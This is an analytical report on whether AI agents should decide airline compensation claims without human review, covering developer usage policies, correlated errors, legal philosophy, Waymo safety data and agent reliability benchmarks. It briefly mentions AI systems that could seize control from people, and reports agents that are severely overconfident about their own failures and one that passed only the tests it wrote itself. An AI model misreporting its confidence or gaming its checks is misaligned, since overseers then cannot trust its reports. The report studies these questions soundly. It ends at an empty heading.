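A company that builds an agent on a commercial AI model must also follow the developer's terms. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in effect since November 20, 2026, prohibit automating "high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". The ban covers decisions, transactions, submissions and other steps that materially affect someone's rights, safety, access to essential services or other important interests. OpenAI lists twelve areas, including housing, employment, insurance, legal matters and essential government services, but introduces the list with "such as", so the ban could also cover other areas.

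An earlier version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* prohibited automating high-stakes "decisions". The new wording is clearer about agents that act on someone's behalf. For example, an agent might fill in and submit a migrant's residence application without anyone reading it. The agent wouldn't be deciding whether the migrant may stay, but a mistake on the form could determine the outcome.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* lists eleven high-risk areas and, unlike OpenAI's, describes specific uses within each. For example, the uses include determining the outcome of a claim in insurance, and rejecting candidates and setting workers' shifts in employment. The list of areas appears exhaustive, because the requirements apply to recommendations "in any of the following" areas.

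Anthropic is also much more specific about what the reviewer must do. Before a company acts on the model's recommendation, a qualified person must meaningfully review it and have the authority to change it. "Qualified" means having the training or experience to evaluate the output in that field, and a licence where the law requires one. The reviewer remains responsible for the result. The company must also tell the person affected by the decision that it used AI.

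Suppose an insurer's claims manager approves 300 rejections in an hour after glancing at a summary of each. At twelve seconds per claim, this would be very hard to defend as meaningful review under Anthropic's terms. OpenAI does not define "human review", so the insurer could at least argue that it had complied. The ICO would probably regard the same rejections as solely automated.

Both companies allow exceptions. OpenAI may exempt a specific partner for a specific use. Anthropic exempts decisions that apply fixed rules without any judgement about the individual, waives review for some wholly favourable decisions, and may agree to different terms with government customers. Anthropic is normally stricter on criminal justice. It prohibits using its models even to suggest decisions such as whom to arrest, whereas OpenAI permits law enforcement uses that it has reviewed and approved.

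Usage policies are contract terms, and the main penalty for breaking them is losing access to the model. A passenger has no contract with OpenAI or Anthropic, so ordinarily couldn't enforce the terms against an airline. The airline could also switch to an open-weight model, which it can download and run itself, and some of these models have licences that don't require a person to decide.

### The airline under the two policies

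If the airline's agent ran on Anthropic's Claude, the requirements probably wouldn't cover its refusals. Flight compensation is not insurance, since the passenger has paid no premium and the airline owes the money by law. The requirements also cover advising individuals on their legal rights and deciding the outcome of a civil matter. Although a refusal letter tells passengers something about their rights, the airline is stating its own position in a dispute rather than advising the passenger or judging the case.

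Suppose the passenger also has travel insurance that pays €250 for a long delay unless bad weather caused it. If the insurer used Claude to decide the claim, a qualified person would have to review a refusal before it took effect. The airline could use the same model to refuse the same amount for the same flight with no review, which is odd when both disputes depend on whether there was a thunderstorm.

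OpenAI's policy is more likely to apply. The areas it lists include "legal" and "financial activities and credit", which are broad enough to cover a statutory payment, and they are only examples. Refusing someone money the law grants them also affects their rights in the ordinary sense of the word. The airline's best counterargument is that €250 is too small to be high-stakes, but that argument is weak for the family owed €2,400. Since an unsupervised agent would decide both kinds of claim, the airline would have to divide its claims by amount or ask OpenAI for an exception.

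Neither policy is likely to cover a shop whose agent refunds a wrongly delivered lamp.

### Rules by sector or by measured risk

One reason to have such rules is that people can apply them without knowing the system's error rate. When the airline launches its agent, it doesn't know how often the agent will misjudge a thunderstorm. An insurer can tell from Anthropic's list that it needs a reviewer before it processes any claims.

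A rule that depended on the error rate would also leave most of the evidence with the deployer, which benefits from a low figure. Wrongful refusals can save the deployer money, so it has little reason to look hard for them. The AI developer is not well placed to find them either. OpenAI may be able to see that an agent refused a claim because of bad weather, but it would need flight and weather records to know whether the refusal was right.

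The objection is that a decision's sector is a poor guide to its risk. Under Anthropic's policy, an insurer needs a qualified reviewer before its agent can pay €20 instead of €30 for a scratched phone, because a partial payment is not wholly favourable, while the airline probably needs no reviewer before its agent refuses a family €2,400. The requirement also does not change with accuracy, so an agent that gets one claim in 10,000 wrong needs the same review as one that gets one in ten wrong. Review could even make the results worse if the reviewers make more mistakes than the agent, although that depends on how well review works in practice. Article 22 is better targeted because it depends on how a decision affects the person, but it does not depend on the error rate either.

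This objection is convincing against a permanent list, but less so against a default list that applies until someone produces good evidence. OpenAI's exceptions could in principle work this way. A company could present an independent audit of its agent's refusals and ask permission to stop reviewing them. But OpenAI says it reviews factors including the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments to comply, and it does not mention a measured error rate. OpenAI would also have to decide what rate was low enough, and a low overall rate might not be sufficient, because an agent that is right about 99% of all claims might still be wrong about most of those that involve a thunderstorm.

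## Error rates that are acceptable on average but not in a single case

Premise 4 (a good average does not excuse a single wrong decision) applies even to the airline, though it may seem too strict there. The airline cannot budget for its agent's errors from the error rate alone. If the agent gets 1% of claims wrong, the airline can expect 1,000 errors a year, but the budget also depends on whether the errors come in clusters and how much the worst of them costs.

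### Errors with a shared cause

Suppose each wrong decision costs €300, which the airline loses if the agent pays an invalid claim and the passenger loses if the agent refuses a valid one. With 1,000 errors a year, the expected cost is €300,000, or 1% of the €30 million that passengers claim.

The number of errors will vary from year to year. If one mistake doesn't change the probability of another, the standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) is √(n·p(1−p)), where n is the number of claims and p is the probability of an error. With n = 100,000 and p = 0.01, this is √990, or about 31. In 95% of years the agent would make between 938 and 1,062 errors, and an airline that set aside €320,000 would run short about once in sixty years.

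An agent's errors are unlikely to be independent, because every claim goes through the same model and the same instructions. If the instructions describe thunderstorms badly, the agent may get hundreds of storm claims wrong in the same way. These are correlated errors, meaning errors that share a cause and so occur together. The correlation, written ρ, is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the agent gets either every claim wrong or none. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, becomes:

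n·p(1−p)·[1+(n−1)ρ]

The term before the bracket is the variance if errors were independent, and the bracket adjusts it for the correlation between errors in each pair of claims. Since 100,000 claims form about five billion pairs, even a slight correlation has a large effect. If ρ is 0.01, the bracket is about 1,001, and the standard deviation rises from 31 to about 995 errors a year, while the average stays at 1,000.

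Such a correlation would not be noticeable in a few claims, because if the agent has wrongly decided one claim, the probability that it gets another randomly chosen claim wrong rises only from 1% to just under 2%. Over ten years, however, the agent might make 667 errors a year for nine years and 4,000 in the tenth, which gives the same average and nearly the same standard deviation. The errors would cost €200,000 in each of the first nine years and €1.2 million in the last. An airline that set aside €320,000 a year would have more than enough for nine years and then be €880,000 short in the tenth.

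Regular audits would limit the damage. An audit of 500 randomly chosen claims would find about twenty errors in the bad year, compared with three or four in a normal one. If the airline noticed the increase after a month and corrected the instructions, it would have about 280 extra errors instead of 3,300.

Human staff also make correlated errors, but usually on a smaller scale. Suppose ten clerks decide 10,000 claims each, and each clerk's errors have a correlation of 0.01 with one another but are uncorrelated with other clerks' errors. The standard deviation is then about 316, less than a third of the agent's. A clerk who misunderstands the rule on thunderstorms affects only a tenth of the claims. This advantage depends on the clerks not sharing the same misunderstandings, since a misleading staff manual could affect all the claims.

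The airline could try to imitate this diversity by having a second model check the first. If each model independently got 1% of claims wrong, both would be wrong on only ten claims a year, but if the second repeated half of the first one's mistakes, both would be wrong on 500. Even models from different developers would probably share some mistakes, because they learn from much of the same public text and the airline would give them the same policy and flight records.

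When companies use the same model, its errors can also affect the same person at each of them. Cen and Raghavan (2022), in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, give the example of a popular hiring algorithm that underestimates a particular applicant. A résumé that one human recruiter dislikes may appeal to another, but every employer using the algorithm will overlook this applicant. The same could happen to a delayed passenger if the airline and her travel insurer use the same model and it wrongly attributes the delay to the weather both times.

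### Rare errors that cost far more

So far every error has cost €300. Suppose instead that one error in 1,000 leads to a dispute costing €500,000, perhaps because the agent's refusal letter falsely accuses a travel agency of forging its customers' documents. The airline can expect one such dispute a year, and it would cost more than all the year's routine errors combined (€300,000), even though only one claim in 100,000 leads to such a dispute.

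The airline could easily miss this. Even if the errors are independent, 37% of years would have no such dispute, and after one of those years the managers might believe errors cost only €300,000. An audit of 500 claims a month would have a 6% chance of including the disputed claim. Even then, the auditor might record it as a routine error, because the travel agency had not yet sued.

In about one year in twelve, there would be three or more such disputes, costing at least €1.5 million. A large airline could absorb that, but a small insurer with the same agent might need to hold a reserve or buy cover.

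The calculation also affects where the airline should spend money on prevention. Halving the routine errors would save €150,000 a year, while halving the number of expensive disputes would save €250,000. The airline may therefore save more by escalating every letter that alleges fraud than by making the agent slightly more accurate on ordinary claims. This works only if staff can tell in advance which kinds of claim could become expensive.

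### One passenger, one claim

A 1% error rate costs an average of €3 per claim, but most passengers lose nothing. If the agent refuses a passenger's valid €250 claim, that passenger loses the full €250. The airline can rely on averages because it handles 100,000 claims, whereas a passenger may have only one.

EU law gives each of these passengers a separate entitlement. Similarly, a company that has paid 99 suppliers still owes the hundredth, and its payment record does not excuse it from paying.

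That settles who owes what, but it doesn't show that a person should decide the claims. Suppose, as before, that staff would get 3,000 claims wrong and the agent only 1,000. If the airline violates a passenger's right whenever the agent wrongly refuses a claim, it also does so whenever staff wrongly refuse one, and staff may do that more often. Someone who cares about individual rights has a good reason to prefer whichever decision-maker causes fewer violations.

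The passengers whom the agent wrongly refuses could reply that the staff might have paid them. If the agent's errors fall evenly across all claims, this reply is weak. Before making a claim, every passenger had a 1% risk of a wrong decision from the agent and a 3% risk from the staff, so each of them would have had reason to choose the agent. The reply is much better if the errors are concentrated on one kind of claim, as in this invented example:

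| Type of claim | Number of claims | Wrong if staff decide | Wrong if the agent decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thunderstorm | 10,000 | 300 (3%) | 900 (9%) |
| Other | 90,000 | 2,700 (3%) | 100 (0.1%) |
| All | 100,000 | 3,000 (3%) | 1,000 (1%) |

The agent triples the risk of error for passengers with thunderstorm claims, who could fairly complain that the airline has improved its average by making more mistakes on their claims. If the staff decide the thunderstorm claims and the agent decides the rest, there are only 400 errors, fewer than if either decided every claim. To identify this option, the airline must measure the error rate separately for each type of claim.

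### Statistics as evidence about one person

Philosophers of law have a well-known puzzle about convicting or suing people on the basis of averages. In L. Jonathan Cohen's example, 1,000 people watch a rodeo, but only 499 have paid. There are no tickets, and the organiser sues one spectator at random. The probability that this spectator didn't pay is 50.1%, and civil courts normally require only that a claim be more likely true than not. Yet hardly anyone thinks the organiser should win. If this evidence were enough, he could sue all 1,000 spectators and win every time, even against the 499 who paid.

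Suppose 95% of the claims about summer delays at an airport are invalid because storms caused most of those delays. An agent that refused every claim would be right 95% of the time, but it would also refuse the valid claim of a passenger whose flight was late because no crew was ready. One explanation of what is wrong here is that the 95% figure would be the same whether or not her claim was valid, whereas a record showing that the airport was closed at her departure time would be evidence about her own case.

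Critics object that all evidence is ultimately statistical. Witnesses misidentify people at some average rate, and a DNA match is convincing because so few people share a profile. A court that preferred a witness who is right 80% of the time to a statistic that is right 95% of the time would make more mistakes. This is a good objection to a general ban on statistical evidence, and philosophers have not agreed on an answer. The airline doesn't need to resolve this dispute, because it can easily look up the individual flight. The new EU rules also require it to name the exact circumstance behind a refusal, so it can't justify one by saying that most similar claims are invalid.

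The puzzle therefore doesn't count against every AI agent. An agent that checks the flight and weather records uses evidence about the individual case, even if the airline trusts it because of its average accuracy. The airline trusts an experienced clerk for the same sort of reason. An accuracy of 99% can justify letting an agent or clerk decide claims, but it cannot be the reason for refusing a particular claim.

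### The right to be an exception

Cen and Raghavan discuss what an organisation owes the people whom an accurate system gets wrong. They use "data-driven rule" to mean the kind of rule behind a credit score, which predicts from past data whether an applicant will repay. Every such rule has exceptions, and nobody knows in advance who they are, because anyone who did could correct the rule. Cen and Raghavan therefore argue that an organisation should not presume that the rule fits a particular person until it has taken enough care to establish that the person is not an exception. It must take more care when the decision could do more harm.

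The amount of care depends on three factors:

- **Harm.** A decision that can do little harm may need only a cursory check. For confining a newborn for life because of a predicted murder, no prediction would be good enough.
- **Individualisation.** This is how much relevant information about the person the rule takes into account.
- **Uncertainty.** Some uncertainty comes from missing information and shrinks as the organisation learns more. The rest is inherent in predicting the future and remains however much it knows.

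American sentencing law already works somewhat like this. Legislatures set mandatory minimum sentences for many crimes to make punishment more consistent. In 1976, however, the US Supreme Court struck down mandatory death sentences because a penalty so serious and irreversible required considering each offender individually.

A Wisconsin judge consulted a risk score, calculated by a secret method, before sentencing Eric Loomis to six years in prison. Loomis argued that this violated his right to an individualised sentence and that the score improperly took his gender into account. The state's supreme court rejected his challenge in 2016, partly because including gender made the score more accurate. Cen and Raghavan object that the score's accuracy across many defendants didn't show that it was suitable for Loomis.

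Their proposal is more moderate than premise 4 may make it sound. An organisation that took appropriate care doesn't violate the right when its system makes a mistake, but one that didn't can violate it even when the system is correct. If a judge sentenced people by tossing a coin, some sentences would be right by luck, but every defendant could still complain. The airline owes the wrongly refused passenger €250 however careful it was, but whether it also wronged her by letting an agent decide depends on the care it took.

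For a thunderstorm claim, suitable care would probably include checking whether other airlines took off in the same hour. Cen and Raghavan mostly discuss predictions, such as whether a borrower will repay, but the passenger's delay has already happened. More of the uncertainty therefore comes from missing records, which the airline can often look up. The rest is usually a question of judgement, such as whether the airline took "all reasonable measures".

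The 2022 proposal's contrast between people and machines is partly out of date for language models. It states that most data-driven rules have fixed inputs, whereas a judge can take new information into account. An agent built on a language model can read a passenger's remark that the plane at the next gate left on time, and check it. The proposal also does not specify how certain an organisation must be before it may inflict a given amount of harm, so two airlines could both accept the proposed right and still disagree about whether €250 justifies a ten-minute review.

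### Whether people are owed a human or a better decision

A passenger might want a human to decide her claim, or she might only want a good decision. Legal scholars disagree about which of these the law should protect. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) finds a right to a human decision in the GDPR and increasingly in American law, but notes that no jurisdiction has defined it precisely. According to *Hardwiring Hercules?* (Cox, 2026), Huq rejects a general right to a human decision and proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" that also protects due process, privacy and equality. A system is well calibrated if its confidence matches its results, so that about 90% of the claims it rates as 90% likely to be valid are valid.

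Calibrated confidence ratings would help the airline decide which claims to escalate, but they are accurate only on average. Among 1,000 claims rated 90% likely to be valid, about 100 are invalid, and the ratings don't show which ones.

Cox has a different objection. The argument that people are owed only a better decision assumes that someone knows what "better" means. Suppose the agent's 1,000 errors are all wrongful refusals, while the staff's 3,000 errors are 500 wrongful refusals and 2,500 overpayments. The agent makes fewer errors but wrongly refuses twice as many people. A manager who thinks refusing a valid claim is worse than overpaying may still not know how much worse. Cox argues that building a machine usually means settling that question in advance, which can prevent the machine from taking the manager's uncertainty into account.

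Her point is more serious for a judge than for an airline. EU law already defines a correct compensation decision, and the airline could report wrongful refusals and overpayments separately instead of adding them up. But it would still have to choose which errors to avoid when the evidence is unclear. An agent would apply that choice to every claim, so the choice would matter more than a single clerk's.

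### When only the average matters

In *Low stakes alignment*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes when good average performance is enough. He calls a situation low-stakes if "we care very little about any small number of decisions". The system's average behaviour then matters over a period much longer than its developers need to collect new data and retrain it. If it starts behaving badly in unfamiliar cases, they can correct it before the bad decisions do much harm in total. In a high-stakes situation, a single decision can be disastrous, so the correction may come too late. Christiano is mainly concerned with AI systems that could seize control from people, but the distinction also applies to compensation claims.

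He expresses the idea mathematically. Let D be the largest difference one decision can make, k the number of decisions before developers can retrain the system on the results, and T the total number of decisions. The aim is for the system's total shortfall, compared with an ideal system, to grow no faster than D·k·√T. When the number of decisions quadruples, this limit only doubles, so the average shortfall allowed per decision shrinks.

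Training methods achieve such a limit for certain simple models. Christiano acknowledges that this is hard to prove for neural networks, the kind of model behind AI agents, but he expects something similar to hold. He adds that the limit is meaningful only if D·k, the damage the system can do before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake.

For the airline's ordinary claims, D is €600, the largest payment. If the airline corrects the agent once a month, k is about 8,300 claims, and D·k is roughly €5 million. Weekly corrections reduce this to about €1.2 million, compared with €30 million in claims a year. The airline can thus lower the stakes by learning faster, without making the agent more accurate. But if a single decision can cause a €500,000 dispute, D·k is nearly €1 billion even with weekly corrections, which is too high a limit to be reassuring.

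Retraining also requires the airline to find out which decisions were wrong. If the airline learns only from complaints, the agent may keep making errors that nobody reports, such as overpayments and wrongful refusals that passengers accept. *Low stakes alignment* allows for feedback that may take years, but wrongful refusals may produce no feedback unless the airline audits them.

The stakes can also differ between the parties, since a refusal that is trivial for the airline may be serious for the passenger. Even decisions that are small for everyone can add up to great harm. Christiano warns that a situation could deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces", none of which people understand.

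### Driverless cars

A good average sometimes seems to be enough, since California allows cars without drivers. A driverless car can kill someone, which is worse than refusing €250, but human drivers make mistakes too. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of US state highway safety offices, complains that people have expected these cars to be flawless "while quietly accepting a human driving record" that kills many people.

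In 2022, the blog post *Humans are very reliable agents* argued that progress on driverless cars seemed to have stalled because driving requires extreme reliability. It estimated roughly one traffic death per 100 million miles in the US, or one in ten billion decisions if a driver makes 100 decisions per mile. Even very good AI models were much less reliable than that, and researchers usually tested models on their average performance. Progress on driverless cars has since resumed, but the argument that a high average can hide rare disasters still holds.

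Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They were in 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone than average human drivers would have been over the same distance in the same areas (0.67 per million miles instead of 3.77, or 841 fewer in total). Crashes that caused serious injury or death were 95% less frequent.

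Waymo did the analysis itself, but it used crash reports that companies must file with the federal road safety regulator, and the data are public. For human drivers, Waymo uses police records from the same counties, adjusted for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and adds an estimate of unreported injury crashes. The comparison excludes freeways.

*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the American road safety institute IIHS, found a very similar reduction in injury crashes, 81%, over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. Crashes serious enough for a person to report to the police were 68% less frequent. This reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin the cars had 4% more such crashes than human drivers, although they had driven relatively little there.

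The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports another limitation of the institute's study. Driverless cars often travel empty, so there are fewer people in them to injure. Waymo replies that its measure includes injuries to anyone else in a crash, and that crashes in which an airbag inflates also fell by 82%. An empty car's airbags still inflate, so empty cars probably explain only a small part of the improvement.

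Waymo doesn't yet claim a statistically reliable reduction in deaths. At one death per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about three deaths over the distance its cars have driven. Cars exactly as dangerous as human drivers would still have about a 7% chance of causing none. The worst outcomes are the hardest to measure because they are rare, which is also why the airline's audit would probably miss the €500,000 dispute.

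### What regulators still restrict

Regulators have acted on particular failures despite the good average. On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into the same construction closure on US Route 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Six days later, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the department found "an imminent hazard to public safety" and that Waymo then stopped freeway driving in all its markets. The three cars probably made the same mistake for the same reason, which would make this an example of correlated errors.

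Waymo had already stopped driving on freeways in May after several cars entered closed sections, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*. The company said it had found room for improvement around construction zones and later resumed the service, but the problem returned within months.

The restriction is consistent with Waymo's safety figures. Those figures cover city streets and are little evidence about freeways, so a regulator can accept them and still limit freeway driving. California's 2026 rules also let officials close an area to driverless cars during an emergency, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. A company whose cars enter anyway may have its permit restricted or suspended. According to a California Assembly paper, Waymo's competitor Cruise lost its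 permits to run a service and to test cars without a driver.

### Why a refusal is different from a crash

Driverless cars are a convincing counterexample to a very strict version of premise 4. Officials let machines make irreversible mistakes partly because the machines make fewer of them than people do, and this seems right when the alternative is hundreds more injury crashes. But the lower average error rate only helps justify allowing the cars on the road. An injured pedestrian can still seek compensation, and the 841 crashes that didn't happen are no defense against that claim. Premise 4 is correct about what the airline owes each passenger, but it doesn't establish that the airline must keep people in charge.

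The case for automating claims is weaker than the case for driverless cars in some respects, but it is stronger in one, because a late payment usually repairs a wrongful refusal, while a death is permanent.

Crashes leave damaged cars and injured people, and American companies must report them, so researchers can count them and compare the totals with decades of police records. Outsiders can't easily count the airline's wrongful refusals, and the airline itself may not know how often its staff get claims wrong, especially if two clerks can disagree about the same file.

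Waymo also has a strong reason to prevent another crash, because a crash damages an expensive car and Waymo may lose its permit, whereas wrongful refusals can save the airline money.

The airline also has more time to involve a person than a self-driving car does. A car that detects a pedestrian must brake before anyone could review the decision. The airline has thirty days to pay or justify a refusal, so the agent can prepare the file and a clerk can decide. Waymo's cars had to be safer than human drivers, but for the airline's thunderstorm claims, the agent should be compared with a clerk who has its help.

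## How reliably current AI agents handle claims and refunds

According to Premise 1, an AI agent gets some cases wrong and cannot reliably tell which ones. An accuracy figure measures only how often the agent is wrong. To test whether it can tell which cases it got wrong, researchers have to compare its confidence in each case with the result, and running the same case several times also helps. Researchers at Princeton University did both in 2026, partly with simulated airline customers who wanted refunds, cancellations and booking changes.

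### A simulated airline

The airline cases come from τ-bench (tau-bench), a 2024 test in which a language model plays the customer and the agent has to help while following the airline's written policy. According to *CAST* (2026), the invented airline has 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent has 13 tools, six of which change records, for example by cancelling a booking. At the end, a program compares the database with the one that a correct agent would have left, so an agent fails if it explains the policy perfectly but never issues the refund.

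This method's accuracy depends on its answer key. Other researchers found errors in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, such as wrong answers and ambiguous instructions, so the Princeton group used the remaining 26.

τ-bench has several successors. τ²-bench adds a telecoms company whose customers must carry out some of the steps themselves, according to *PolicyGuide* (2026), and it includes requests that the agent must refuse because the policy forbids them. τ³-bench has an updated airline policy, as *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) notes. In *τ^τ-Bench* (2026), an AI system has to build the customer service agent itself. One such system built an agent for a shop and wrote ten tests for it, all of which the agent passed. The agent then failed about two-fifths of the hidden tests, which involved parts of the shop's policy that the ten tests had never reached. An airline that tests its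 agent only on the claims its managers happen to think of could get a similar surprise.

### How the Princeton group measured reliability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. Besides the airline tasks, they used 165 tasks from GAIA, a general-assistant benchmark whose questions require steps such as searching the web and reading files. They took four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where a good average has never been enough to get a system approved:

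| Dimension | What it measures | How the researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether the agent gets the same result, by a similar route and at a similar cost, when it repeats a task | Five identical runs of each task |
| Robustness | Whether the agent still succeeds when conditions change slightly | Five rewordings of each request, with realistic typos and abbreviations; faults such as timeouts in 20% of tool calls; renamed fields and reformatted dates |
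| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence indicates that it has succeeded | A rating from 0 to 100 that the agent gives itself after each task |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the consequences could be | A second AI model that reads the transcript and looks for violations |

The overall reliability score averages the first three. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out because an average could hide rare disasters.

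### Two agents that are right 90% of the time

The most useful part of the study for a claims department is its measure of consistent results. Let p be the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at a particular task. The variance of a single run is p(1−p), which is largest, at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives the consistency score for that task:

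1 − 4p(1−p) = (2p−1)²

Each task's score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds in half the runs. The overall score is the average over all tasks.

Two agents can both be 90% accurate and score differently. Agent A has a 90% chance of success on every task, so it scores (1.8−1)², or 0.64. (With only five runs per task, its measured score would average about 0.71, because it will often get a task right five times in a row by luck.) Agent B always solves the same nine tasks out of every ten and always fails the tenth, so it scores 1 on every task and 1 on average.

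Agent B is much easier to supervise. If the tasks it always fails are the thunderstorm claims, auditors will soon notice. Clerks can then take over those claims, and the agent will make no mistakes on the rest. Agent A could be wrong on any claim, so clerks would have to check every decision. It would also treat passengers with identical claims differently. If 180 people claim for the same late flight, agent A will pay about 162 and refuse about 18.

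Agent B's consistency is also a risk, though, because it would refuse all 180 passengers if their flight were one it gets wrong. Such correlated errors can give the airline a very bad year. Repeating the decision would not help agent B, but the airline could cheaply improve agent A by having it decide each claim five times before acting and then follow the majority. If the runs were independent, the majority would be right 99.1% of the time.

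Many researchers instead use pass^k, or repeated-run success, which is the probability that k runs of the same task all succeed. For five runs, it is 59% for agent A (0.9⁵) and 90% for agent B. If c of an agent's n runs of a task succeed, the estimate is the number of ways to choose k successful runs divided by the number of ways to choose any k runs. For example, four successes in five runs give an estimated pass^2 of 6/10. Unlike the consistency score, pass^k gives an agent no credit for failing every time.

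Rabanser and colleagues conclude that an agent like A, whose failures nobody can predict, could still make a good assistant but should not work alone. A clerk who reviews agent A's proposals can catch the bad ones before they affect passengers.

### What two years of new models changed

Accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks over the 24 months of model releases, but overall reliability rose far less, improving moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that consistent behaviour is easier in the airline tasks because they are more structured. That is mildly encouraging for the airline, since a compensation claim is more like a booking change than an open-ended web search.

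Agents often failed when they repeated a task they could solve. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model finds more ways to approach a task. The agents also tended to take the same kinds of steps in a different order each time, which makes their work harder to audit. The researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' output wherever the developer allowed it, so a real company's customers could see even more variation.

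Agents did better on robustness, and most coped well with faults and reformatted data. Reworded requests caused more trouble, but mainly on GAIA. On the airline tasks, most of the leading models lost little accuracy when the customer made typos or used abbreviations, so an airline has less reason to worry that a badly written claim will confuse its agent.

On the airline tasks, the AI judge checked for unauthorised changes to bookings, wrong amounts, missing identity checks and exceptions made under pressure from the customer. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model. The newest models broke the rules much less often, and serious violations were rare. The judge's instructions on wrong amounts listed excessive refunds, incorrect credits and incorrect charges, but not wrongful refusals. An agent that wrongly refused a refund would fail the task but might not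 break any of these rules, so the safety results could miss the error that matters most to passengers.

### Whether confidence reveals the errors

The study found that calibration, the match between an agent's confidence and its success rate, had improved noticeably, especially in Anthropic's Claude models. But even well-calibrated confidence ratings may not show which claims the agent got wrong, so this improvement doesn't necessarily count against premise 1.

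Premise 1 depends on what researchers call discrimination, which is whether the agent is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. To measure it, researchers pair every success with every failure and calculate the share of pairs in which the success has the higher confidence. For example, an agent that gets 90 of 100 claims right has 90 successes and 10 failures, which make 900 pairs. A score of 1 means the agent was more confident in every success than in any failure, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

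Discrimination generally improved on the airline tasks, but on GAIA it stagnated or got worse in some of the newest models. But even on the airline tasks, all the agents were severely overconfident, and the newer Claude models improved only modestly. For most models, setting aside the lowest-confidence airline cases raised accuracy no more than setting aside cases at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did somewhat better.

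The study's overall predictability score can hide this problem. The score is 1 minus the average squared difference between the agent's confidence and the result, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. An agent that gets 90% of claims right and reports 90% confidence in every one scores 0.91. If it reported 100% confidence in every one, it would still score 0.90. Any agent that is usually right can therefore score well even if its confidence is no lower on the claims it gets wrong.

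The second half of premise 1 holds for most of the models in the study, at least when they rate themselves. Rabanser and colleagues used self-ratings because ordinary users of commercial models can always obtain them. The airline could instead have a second model assess the work, or treat disagreement between repeated runs as a warning. Comparing repeated runs would catch many of agent A's errors but none of agent B's.

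### How far the results can be trusted

Even if an agent solved all 26 airline tasks, it might still fail up to 11% of similar tasks, at the usual 95% confidence level, because 26 is a very small sample. For an airline with 100,000 claims, that could mean anything from no errors to 11,000.

The researchers also used only one scaffold (the software that connects the model to its tools and instructions) for each benchmark. This choice can affect results a lot. In October 2026, the news site EconoTimes reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, depending on the test setup. A company that builds its scaffold carefully might get a more reliable agent from the same model than the Princeton group did.

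Another weakness is the AI judge, GPT-4o, which is older than most of the models it assessed and can make mistakes. The harm score is also lenient, because it counts some errors as "low" that the judge's instructions described as medium. I trust the finding about repeated runs more than the safety results, because a program checked the airline outcomes against the database without relying on a judge's interpretation.

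### Agents that work through a screen

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that operate a computer through its screen, much as DeepL's refund agent does, using OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% in all ten. One successful refund in a demonstration is therefore poor evidence that the next one will work.

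Three models remained inconsistent even without the randomness in how language models choose their words. Removing it made two smaller models more reliable and the third less so, but all three still succeeded less often three times in a row than once. Small cosmetic changes to the screen also affected reliability. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in all three attempts on 61% of tasks when the screen stayed the same, and on 56% when it varied.

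Clearer instructions helped more. Rewriting each task to spell out what counted as success raised the GPT-5 agent's rate of succeeding in all three attempts from 45% to 58%, and Claude's from 61% to 67%. Feedback after failed attempts raised the rates further, but it came from a simulated user with access to the test's grading, which a real passenger would not have.

An airline can write better instructions without waiting for a better model. For example, it can state exactly which records prove that a flight landed more than three hours late. Defining "all reasonable measures" to avoid a delay is much harder, so clearer instructions will probably help least with disputed claims.

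### Right answers reached the wrong way

*CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 120 customer service tasks in regulated fields, including insurance and government benefits. The agents achieved the correct outcome in 69% of the 840 runs, but they both achieved it and followed the required procedure in only 14% of runs.

When a customer phones a bank to report an unauthorised payment, US rules require the bank to say during the call if it wants written confirmation, and to give an address. An agent that files the dispute correctly but leaves this out has still failed the customer, who may not send the letter. The new EU rules require an airline to name the exact circumstance that justifies a refusal, so an agent that correctly refuses a claim without naming it would make a similar mistake.

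The 14% figure probably makes serious failures look more common than they were, because a run failed if the agent missed any requirement, however minor. The researchers interpreted the regulations themselves, with software engineers reviewing their work, and they do not claim that each failure broke the law. But even the more generous figure of 69% would be far too low for an agent that decides alone.

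CXBench runs each model only once per task, so it doesn't show whether an agent would decide the same insurance claim the same way twice. In the Princeton airline tasks, which are better evidence on this question, agents often reached different results on identical requests. Deciding whether a fare's conditions allow a refund is similar to deciding whether the law entitles a passenger to compensation. New York City's official chatbot gave businesses illegal advice, and Rabanser and colleagues argue that repeatedly asking it the same question before launch would have exposed conflicting answers. But a chatbot that gives the same wrong legal answer every time would pass that test, so a company also needs someone who knows the law to check the answers.

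### Agents that cheat

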